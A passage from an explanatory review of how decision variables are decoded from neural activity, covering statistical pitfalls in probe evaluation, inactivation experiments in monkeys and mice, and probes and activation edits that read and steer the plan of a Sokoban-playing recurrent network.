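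The AUC for this signal would still be 0.5, because a random right case is equally likely to score above or below a random left one. A probe that reads activations averaged over a language model's whole answer could have the same problem if one choice tends to come with longer answers, since averages over more tokens tend to vary less.

### Small test sets

A probe that guesses between two equally common choices will get at least 31 of 50 test cases right 6% of the time, and at least 32 right 3% of the time. A probe therefore needs 32 correct answers (64%) to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. One with a true accuracy of 60% would pass only about a third of the time.

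*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) estimates how far a cross-validated accuracy typically lies from the true accuracy. With 100 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth nine times in ten. This is the best case, because it ignores the variation that comes from training the decoder. In simulations that included training, and in real brain data, the range was about 10 points either way. Among 642 brain-imaging studies, the median sample size was 89.

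Researchers often estimate the error in a cross-validated accuracy score from how much accuracy varies between folds. This underestimates the error because the folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, the resulting error bars were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. If the cases are independent, a better method is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

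Published accuracies tend to be lower in larger studies. This could be because small studies produce more extreme scores and journals mostly publish the high ones. But larger studies also tend to include more varied people and scanners, which could make the task harder.

How the data are split also affects the error. In *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of splitting the data on 31 decoding tasks. They ran cross-validation on half of each dataset and checked the estimates against the other half. Leaving out one sample at a time gave scores that were much too high when the samples came from the same person, because neighbouring samples were alike. Leaving out a whole session or person removed most of this bias. The best estimates came from repeatedly holding out a random 20% of the sessions or people, 10 to 50 times. Even so,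 errors of 10 points remained common, since repeated splits reuse the same data.

### Reporting the best of many scores

Suppose a language model has 40 layers, none of which contains information about the choice, and a researcher tests a probe on each layer with 50 cases. If the scores are independent, the best layer will score about 65% on average, and at least one layer has a 73% chance of reaching the threshold of 32 correct cases. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations. But researchers may also try several token positions and penalties, which gives them more scores to choose from.

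Varoquaux used data from Haxby and colleagues' experiment on faces and objects to show how much this can matter. He swapped the labels in every other session, so that no decoder should have done better than chance. He then ran about 50 standard analyses that differed in the classifier, the number of voxels and the amount of smoothing. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one analysis reached 71% with only four.

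The remedy is nested cross-validation, which has two loops. The outer loop sets aside a test fold, and the inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining cases to choose the layer, token position and penalty. The researcher retrains the probe on those cases with the chosen settings, scores it on the test fold, then repeats this for each of the other folds. Different folds may select different layers, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than any one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method to predict, before a model wrote any code, whether the code would be correct. It chose the layer and penalty together inside each outer training set and reported an AUC of 0.881.

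Choices made before seeing the data don't need an inner cross-validation loop. Varoquaux and colleagues found that decoders with a default L2 penalty generally predicted about as well as those with a tuned one, so fixing the penalty in advance loses little accuracy.

Choosing neurons on the full dataset is a more serious error, because the choice then uses the test labels. Suppose we have 50 cases and 4,000 neurons that are all noise. If we keep the 20 neurons that best separate left from right across all 50 cases, then cross-validate a probe on them, its accuracy will usually be above 90%. This happens because we chose each neuron partly for how well it happened to fit the cases that later serve as the test set. If we choose the 20 neurons again within each training set, accuracy falls to about 50%.

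Sasse and colleagues cite a study that claimed 91% accuracy at predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The paper was retracted because its feature selection method was prone to leakage.

### Slow drift and nonsense correlations

Ordinary cross-validation assumes that trials are independent, but neighbouring trials in a recording are often alike. Electrodes move, animals tire, and firing rates rise and fall over many minutes. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example from the International Brain Laboratory's mouse task, in which the side where the stimulus is more likely to appear changes about every 100 trials. If an electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron's firing will seem to depend on which side was more likely.

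Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated the problem with ten drifting neurons and 200 trials. The neurons had no connection to the behaviour they were supposed to predict. In one version, the behavioural variable switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, like the more likely side in the mouse task. In the other, it drifted continuously, as running speed might. Harris counted how often a linear decoder predicted held-out trials better than a guess made without the neurons:

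| How the trials were split | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 100% | 100% |
| Folds of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |

Random folds fail because almost every test trial has close neighbours in the training set. Folds of consecutive trials reduce this problem, but a trend can last for the whole session. If a neuron's firing happens to rise while the animal slows down, a decoder trained on most of the session will often predict the animal's speed in the rest.

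More trials from the same session don't solve the problem, because they can't show whether the relationship would appear again in a new session. Researchers therefore need a null distribution, the range of scores they would get if the two signals were unrelated but still drifted. Harris recommends two ways to get one.

**Simulated sessions**, or pseudosessions, work when the experimenter generated the variable at random. The researcher uses the same random rule to generate many alternative sequences, retrains the decoder to predict each one from the real neural data, and checks whether the real sequence is easier to predict than the alternatives. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* used 1,000 simulated sessions per recording to test whether neural activity reflected which side the mouse should expect.

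**Session permutation** works for an animal's choices, which the experimenter can't simulate with a known rule. The researcher pairs the neural activity from each session with the behaviour from another session and checks whether the true pairings give better predictions. Harris advises using at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. The sessions must have the same number of trials, so *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* shortened the longer ones.

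Session permutation can still mislead if the sessions differ in other ways. For example, if both the recordings and the animal's performance get worse from day to day, activity will best match same-day behaviour even if neither affects the other.

Drift is especially easy to mistake for a value signal, because an animal's estimate of an action's value also changes gradually as it learns. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) proposes comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from other sessions as well as its own. Researchers usually count a t-value above 2 as significant, but in simulated neurons with slow drift, the threshold had to be substantially higher to keep false positives at 5%.

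### Prompts, episodes and rollouts

A probing dataset for a language model often contains many versions of the same thing, such as prompts from one template, tokens from one episode, or several answers (rollouts) to one question. If some versions are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can score well on the test set by recognising the template, episode or question, without reading the decision variable. This can happen even though the model's activations on one prompt normally don't depend on the previous prompt.

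The remedy is to keep related cases in the same fold. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this with six answers to each prompt, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) did it with sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as men or women. For tool-using agents, *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) kept every step of a task together, including repeats of the task under other conditions. It also used only the training tasks to set the rescaling of the activations. In nested cross-validation, the inner folds generally need the same grouping, or the inner loop may choose settings that help the probe recognise questions.

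In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to pick the best of several candidate answers, where chance was 28%. An earlier version of the paper gave an accuracy of 66.9%, but Kirin reports that 195 items had clashing identification numbers, so related answers ended up on both sides of the cross-validation split. Without those items, the accuracy was 62.7%. Kirin also calculates error bars by resampling whole questions, since four answers to one question provide less evidence than answers to four different questions.

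Related cases can also push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model remembers. Each example came in two nearly identical versions, one with a contradiction and one without. When Yen split the versions at random, a test case often had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%. Keeping both versions of each example in the same set raised it to 56%.

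Grouping sometimes barely changes the score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all the variants of a problem together changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models. The scores were already close to 1, which left little room for leakage to raise them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested probes on tokens from long sequences. The median R² was 0.986 when training and test tokens were mixed at random and 0.976 when they came from different sequences. But for one type of sequence, the stricter splits showed a steady decline in R² that the random split hid.

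Agreement between the two kinds of split is evidence about leakage only if the dataset contains related cases. *GRADE* (2026), which studies records of agents at work, makes this point about datasets in which agents rarely or never repeat a task.

Even with grouped folds, the training and test cases come from the same kinds of prompt. A harder test is to try the probe on a new template or task, which shows whether it detects something common to the different settings. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a request called for. They got all three parts of the answer right for 94.0% of ordinary requests but only 60.5% of requests with misleading wording. Text-only classifiers scored 36% to 39% on the misleading requests, so the probes had picked up more than those classifiers could. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept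 Probing* (2025), the average accuracy of harmfulness probes fell from 0.90 on the ordinary test set to 0.65 on a different kind of data.

The first score can still be correct after a drop like this, because the right split depends on where the model will be used, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. A monitor that will only be used on one template can be tested on that template, but anyone who claims to have found an agent's decision variable needs to test on new tasks.

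### Which readouts benefit from each error

Leakage between related cases mostly favours the distributed classifier, because its thousands of weights can fit the peculiarities of each template or question, while a single neuron with one cut-off can memorise very little. A random split can therefore make a distributed code look necessary when a single neuron would predict equally well on new questions. Slow drift has a similar effect, because a classifier with more neurons has more ways to match a trend.

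Reporting the best of many scores is more misleading in a search for single neurons, because there are so many to choose from. If 4,000 independent neurons contain no information about the choice and we test each on 50 cases, the best will score about 75% on average. To allow for 4,000 tests, we would have to require at least 40 correct predictions out of 50. Alternatively, we could choose the neuron on one set of cases and test it on another, where a useless neuron would score about 50%.

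A correction for the number of tests doesn't help if the cases are dependent, because each test is itself invalid. As a satirical demonstration, Meijer compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum. About 70% were significantly correlated with a price, and about 35% still were after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Counterbalancing errors and differences in variance can affect any readout with a fitted cut-off. Görgen and colleagues give examples of both that use a single number per case. Small test sets make every readout's score uncertain.

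A direction fixed in advance isn't fitted to the test data, but it can still score well by chance. Yen applied the contradiction probe, without retraining, to 170 statements in which a model had either copied a false date from a passage or replaced it with the true one. In the last layer, the probe's AUC was 0.98. But the two groups of statements differed so much that random directions in the same layer had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. In another layer, the probe's AUC of 0.91 was within the range for random directions. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer's result was significant, and only with two of Yen's three methods of generating random directions.

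## Does a decodable choice signal drive the choice in a brain?

A decodable choice signal doesn't necessarily drive the choice. Researchers found that silencing an area of monkey cortex whose firing closely tracks decisions had little effect on the monkeys' choices, while silencing an area with a much weaker choice signal badly impaired them. But little effect from silencing an area doesn't prove that it had no role, because a brain can make up for the loss of an area it normally uses.

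### The decoder's dictum

Many researchers who decode a variable from a brain region go on to conclude that the region represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. By "represents" they mean that the pattern carries the information and has a function in the brain because it does. They reconstruct the argument for the dictum in four steps:

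1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in the joint activity of many neurons, there must be some way to decode it, because other parts of the brain have to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own readout that anything it can decode is in a usable format.

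The fourth step is the most important. A neuron takes approximately a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can read a variable, a single neuron that received the same pattern could read it in one step. Defenders of the dictum call such information explicit. They reject nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that isn't explicit, as in the earlier example of classifying images from activity in the retina.

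Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but object that they are "informationally greedy". A linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. It can therefore decode a variable that no neuron reads, even if a neuron could.

In brain scans of people watching moving patterns, a classifier identified the motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% from the human counterpart of area MT. Yet most cells in MT encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Later work traced the difference to a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how its neurons encode motion. The region with the best decoding may therefore not be the one that mainly represents the variable. Poor decoding also doesn't show that a region lacks the information.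 In one part of the monkey brain, fMRI classifiers failed to identify individual faces, although single neurons there distinguish them well.

Decoding is more persuasive evidence when the decoded information also predicts behaviour. In one experiment, a classifier could read the category of a shape from a higher visual area only when people answered correctly, but could read it from early visual areas whether or not the answer was correct. This suggests that the answers depended on the higher area. Ritchie and colleagues don't think this is enough, since a region may contain information that only correlates with the information the brain uses. They would give more weight to a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the layout of the activity patterns, for instance from each pattern's distance to the classifier's boundary.

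That test is stricter, but it doesn't establish causation, because an area with no influence on the choice would also pass if it received an exact copy of the decision variable.

### A signal needs a receiver

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that a signal is information only for a receiver that can decode it. When researchers fit a classifier, they are the receiver, and they can weight the recorded neurons however they like. In an explanation of how the brain chooses, the receiver must be another part of the brain.

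A thermostat shows how the same signal can have different effects. In one design, a temperature gauge sends a current down a wire, and the heater stays on as long as the current flows. In another, each burst of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. Someone who measured only the current in the wire couldn't tell the designs apart.

A neuron's firing rate may predict the choice even though the next area responds only to the precise timing of its spikes, or only when a particular group of neurons fires together. V1 sends its output to a small number of visual areas, so researchers first need to establish whether its firing changes the activity there. A correlation between V1 firing and a button press many steps later doesn't establish this.

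### Silencing the stronger choice signal

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), the region of parietal cortex where Steinemann and colleagues found the running total that predicted choices and reaction times. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion.

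The average choice probability, which measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the choice when the stimulus is the same, was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Under the Gaussian formulas above, a guess based on one neuron would be right about 64% of the time in LIP and 53% in MT.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area at a time. Using electrodes a millimetre away, they confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing.

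| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

In three of the MT sessions, the researchers also moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, and the monkeys' performance recovered. The loss was therefore not due to drowsiness or lack of effort.

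The LIP injections did affect choices in a different task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.88% less often. The drug was evidently working, but the monkeys could still judge motion almost normally without those neurons. LIP in the other hemisphere might have compensated, so in six more sessions the researchers put both targets on the side affected by the drug, and again found no clear impairment.

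### A deficit that fades

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found that inactivating LIP does affect decisions, but only temporarily. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then tried to silence as many of them as possible in one hemisphere, using muscimol in three monkeys and a genetic method in the fourth.

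In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. In sessions with a clear early bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other target was correct. The bias gradually faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

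Recordings showed that the silenced neurons stayed inactive throughout each session, and two monkeys tested at the end still preferred treats on the unaffected side. So other neurons must have compensated during the decision task. The experiment doesn't identify them, but they could be elsewhere in LIP, in the other hemisphere or in the frontal cortex.

Jeurissen and colleagues inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. They suspect that the smaller injections left enough working neurons for the monkeys to compensate almost at once. This is plausible but unproven, and Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. The tasks also differed. The moving elements in the earlier study were easy to see, which may have given the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

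The later result is good evidence that LIP normally influences these choices, but not that it accumulates the evidence. Inactivation mostly shifted the monkeys' preference between the targets, as a change in the targets' values would, and its effect on their sensitivity to the evidence was inconsistent. This inconsistency doesn't rule out accumulation in LIP, because LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for both options.

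LIP may also matter more for a part of the decision that these experiments did not isolate. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* cites an inactivation study in which LIP contributed more to evaluating the stimulus than to selecting the action. Katz and colleagues had placed a target, not the motion, in the part of the visual field that the drug affected.

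Inactivation can also make an area appear to perform a computation that it doesn't. Silencing the area may impair behaviour only because it disrupts a second area that depends on its input.

### Similar signals with different functions

LIP sends signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps launch eye movements. When averaged over trials, activity looks similar in the two areas and predicts the choice in both. But simultaneous recordings in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* showed that, on single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down like a noisy running total, while colliculus activity came in short bursts, usually just before the eye movement.

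The researchers suspected that the bursts end the decision once the total in LIP is high enough. If so, silencing the colliculus on one side should raise the bound (B in the earlier model) for the opposite choice. The monkeys should then make that choice less often and more slowly, but become more sensitive to the motion because they gather more evidence. All three effects appeared. In a fitted model, the bound rose by 31.9% after a muscimol injection and by 6.6% after a saline injection. The model also needed a constant bias against the affected side, so the higher bound didn't explain the whole effect.

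While the colliculus was inactive, activity in LIP built up for longer and was about 28% higher just before the decision ended. A decoder that predicted the choice equally well from both areas would not have shown that LIP carries the running total of evidence while the colliculus helps to stop the buildup.

### Where silencing mouse cortex changes the choice

*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) compares signals with causal effects across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Mice turned a wheel towards whichever of two striped patches had the higher contrast, or kept it still if there was no patch. This task let the researchers separately decode whether a patch was present on one side, whether the mouse would move, and which way it would turn.

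Information about the patches was mostly in visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Signals that the mouse was about to move had spread to most of the imaged cortex by 25 ms before the movement. Imaging found no signals before the movement about which way the mouse would turn, and recordings found them in only 2.3% of neurons in the secondary motor cortex.

In a separate experiment, a laser silenced one of 52 sites at a time. When both patches had the same contrast, silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the patch on the opposite side by 35%, and silencing secondary motor cortex reduced them by 22%. Across sites, the effect was proportional to how well the researchers could decode the patch on the opposite side. Movement signals were strongest in the primary motor and touch-processing areas, but silencing those areas had little effect on whether the mice moved.

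Silencing visual cortex had the largest effect, but a researcher who looked only for activity that distinguished left from right choices would have missed this area. Visual cortex influences the choice by supplying the evidence, and a decoder that holds the stimulus constant removes most of that signal.

The laser silenced each site on only about 1.4% of trials, in random order, so the mice had little chance to adapt between trials. They could still have compensated within a trial. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys did so when researchers used light to suppress neurons in MT.

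The effect of silencing an area can also depend on the animal's strategy. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed imaging and inactivation data from mice that alternated between following the evidence and mostly favouring one side. Inactivation tended to increase the side bias when the mice were following the evidence and to reduce it when they were already biased, so averaging over all trials could hide both effects.

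### How a choice signal can be present without being used

A choice signal may come from feedback. Once activity in later areas begins to favour an option, those areas can send signals back to sensory areas, where neural activity then predicts a choice it did not cause. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* separates the effects of the stimulus from those of the choice in two areas of the monkey brain, and warns that choice probabilities can reflect such feedback. But feedback may also affect the choice by pushing a decision that is still forming towards its bound.

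**Copies of motor commands** are another source, and may explain why so much of the mouse cortex became active before the wheel turned. **Correlated noise** is a third, as in the earlier example of a neuron outside the pool that predicted the choice.

With **redundancy**, by contrast, the brain may use the signal even though silencing it doesn't change the choice. Suppose two areas carry identical copies of the decision variable V, and a later stage adds them and chooses according to the sign. Silencing one area halves the total but never changes its sign, so every choice stays the same. If the later stage waited for the total to reach a bound, decisions would take longer, but an experiment that fixes the viewing time could miss the delay. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem with ablation in artificial networks.

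### Choice signals that survive inactivation

Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tried to separate these sources using local field potentials, which are voltage changes produced by many neurons together. Muscimol stops the neurons near the electrode from firing but doesn't stop input arriving from elsewhere, so part of the field potential remains. If that part still contains a choice signal, the local neurons can't be passing the signal on.

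The researchers reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged motion, with electrodes in MT, and two that judged shapes, with electrodes in a visual area called V4. Inactivation impaired all four, so both areas were contributing to the task. For each range of frequencies, the researchers calculated how well the strength of the field potential predicted the choice:

| Frequency | Choice probability before | Choice probability after |
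|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The faster signal disappeared and the slower one hardly changed. Hou and colleagues conclude that the faster signal is consistent with a causal influence on the choice and the slower one is not. Their conclusion about the slower signal is safer. Muscimol silences all local firing, including firing caused by feedback, so the faster signal could have disappeared even if it was feedback. The slower signal didn't act through the silenced neurons, but it may have come from neurons elsewhere that did influence the choice.

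Below 30 Hz, the results varied between monkeys and partly reflected the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, prestimulus activity had a higher choice probability after unrewarded trials than after rewarded ones.

The choice signals appeared on average 101 to 116 ms after the stimulus in every frequency range, with no reliable differences between ranges. This weakens arguments from timing, such as Britten and colleagues' inference that an early choice signal in MT must contribute to the decision.

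### Choice-selective cells in a random network

Even an untrained network can contain cells that seem built for a decision. In experiments where rodents judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow, many neurons in the parietal cortex were weakly selective for one answer. A linear decoder over the population was about 70% to 85% accurate. A natural explanation is that the cortex contains groups of neurons specially wired for each choice.

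In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) simulated untrained networks with random connection strengths, in which any two cells had a 20% chance of being connected. Each network received irregular pulses at an average of 8 or 16 per second. The researchers scaled the pulses to keep average activity the same at both rates, so a decoder couldn't succeed just by measuring overall activity.

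In 14 such networks, an average of about 36% of cells (range 14% to 82%) were significantly selective for the fast or slow pulses. Linear decoders were 69% to 86% accurate, close to the figures from the animals. Each cell received a different random mix of inputs and responded nonlinearly, so some happened to respond more to one rate than the other.

When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates to 10 and 20 pulses per second, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost their selectivity. If selectivity comes from random wiring, it should change with the details of the task, which experimenters can test.

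The simulated networks made no choices, and "choice" meant the correct answer on each trial. The result therefore explains how a decoder could read the stimulus category from an area with no special wiring for it, but not how activity could predict different choices in response to the same stimulus, which choice probability measures. The match with the recordings also doesn't prove that parietal cortex is randomly wired.

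### Acting on the decoded state

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) used a decoder's output to control the experiment while the decision was still forming. They recorded from 192 electrodes in the premotor and motor cortex of two monkeys judging moving dots. A linear decoder updated its estimate of the decision variable, in log odds, every 10 ms. A value of 3 meant odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance, that the monkey would choose the predicted side.

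In the first experiment, the dots vanished as soon as the estimate reached a preset value, and the monkey had to answer immediately. The choices matched the predicted probabilities to within 2 percentage points on average. The stimulus alone predicted 74.5% of choices in one monkey and 71.5% in the other. Adding the average estimate for the same motion strength and time raised these figures by 2 to 3 points, and adding the estimate from the trial itself raised them by more than another 10 points. The moment-to-moment changes in the estimate were therefore not just noise in the decoder.

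The second experiment stopped the dots when the estimate switched firmly from one side to the other. The researchers detected 2,712 of these apparent changes of mind. As in earlier studies of behaviour, they were more common when the motion was weak, and more often corrected a mistake than caused one. The experiment is a stronger check than Kaufman and colleagues could make on free choices, because the monkey had to answer just after the switch.

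In the third experiment, the researchers made the motion slightly stronger to the left or right for 200 ms when the estimate reached a preset value. This pulse had less effect on both the estimate and the choice when the estimate was already high, even after controlling for elapsed time, as we would expect if the monkey had often already committed to an answer.

These experiments show that the decoded value tracks how committed the monkey is and how easily new evidence can sway it. They don't show that the recorded neurons cause the choice, because the researchers changed the picture on the screen and not the neural activity. Neurons that only carried an accurate copy of the decision state would have given the same results. Peixoto and colleagues call the decoded value only a proxy for that state.

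Stimulating neurons can test whether they influence a choice. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports electrical stimulation at 56 sites in a deep brain area where neurons carry signals about both value and choice. Two monkeys had to decide whether to accept the first object they saw. Stimulation at some sites made them more likely to accept it, and stimulation at others made them less likely. The effects were clearest for objects of medium value, where the decision was presumably closest. But electrical stimulation can also activate connected areas, as Katz and colleagues point out about an earlier experiment on LIP, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the signal recorded at the site caused it.

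*A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* describes a more selective method that uses light to activate chosen neurons at a moment determined by the population's activity. Its proof of principle used mice that judged whether sandpaper was smooth or rough. Researchers could use it to wait until the activity predicted a mistake, activate the pattern for the correct answer, and see whether the mouse got it right.

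## Where do game-playing agents keep their goals and plans?

An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban keeps its planned moves in several dozen channels, many of which researchers can read one at a time without a probe. Editing these channels changes the agent's moves more reliably than editing along a probe's directions, although for some moves the difference is small. Tests like this are much easier in artificial agents than in animals, because a researcher can change only one activation and rerun the same game.

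### A puzzle that rewards planning

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. An agent that plans its route before pushing therefore has a large advantage.

Most of the work on this game uses a network called DRC(3,3), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with 32 channels each, so every square of the board has its own activation in each of 96 channels. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through its layers. It carries activations over from tick to tick and from move to move.

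DRC(3,3) is a model-free agent, meaning it learns from rewards and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Yet it solves more levels when given extra computation steps before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it had learned to plan.

### Decoding a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for a plan inside a game-playing agent (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of the four directions, or "never" if the agent doesn't do this later in the episode.

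For most squares the answer is "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages separate scores for the five answers. Each score is high only if the probe finds most cases of that answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer.

The simplest probe receives the 32 activations of one layer at a single square. It has one direction for each of the five answers, which makes 160 weights, and it uses the same weights at every square. A larger version also receives the activations at the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights.

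As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board, and these did far worse than the probes on the network's activations. The activation probes therefore weren't simply working out the agent's route from the positions of the walls and boxes. Including the neighbouring squares helped the baseline considerably but barely helped the activation probes. A square's surroundings help predict what will happen there, but the network has already combined that information and stored the result at the square itself.

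When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. Some changed course after reaching an obstacle. They also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks in each. The probes predicted its later moves better after more ticks, as we would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

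### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move that leads along it. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar length.

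There were 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table gives the success rates:

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions did much better than random ones on average, so the agent seems to use these representations. But random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five random directions for the agent's route. One possible reason is that almost any strong disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem without the control.

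The levels were also simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on difficult levels, using their own DRC(3,3) network. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and their agent probe had an F1 score of 72.3%. The box probe could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

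They also used a more precise edit. If h is the activation vector and p is the probe's direction for the desired move, the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − pᵀh) / pᵀp

The edit does nothing if the score is already above α. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

On average, the edits redirected a box in 49.3% of cases and the agent in 7.1%. Box edits tended to fail when the new move would have trapped the box against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. On this best-case measure, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

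The agent probe's low score contrasts with success rates above 90% in the handmade levels. In those levels, the agent only had to choose between two routes, and Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent or box currently was. They suggest that activations at other squares still held the old plan and conflicted with the edit.

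### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the same network by eye. In many of them, a high activation at a square means that a box there, or the agent, will later move in a particular direction. They counted 59 of these "path channels": 20 for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next action, eight mostly mark the targets, boxes or agent, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

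Each direction has several channels, partly because different channels cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones. This lets the network plan two different moves from one square. If one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it, a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. Once the first box has gone, a short-term "down" channel becomes active. Bush and colleagues' box probe predicts only the next push from each square, which doesn't require distinguishing the two kinds of channel.

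To test whether the network relies on path channels to store its plan, the researchers set the channels' stored values to zero and had the network recompute them from a single observation. This removed what the channels had carried over from earlier steps but kept what the network could work out from that observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, and the share of levels solved still fell by 41.3%.

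They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and compared the results with those for the probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
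| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are the least informative about planning. The network's output layer reads the next move from the four pooled channels, so editing those channels is almost the same as editing the output.

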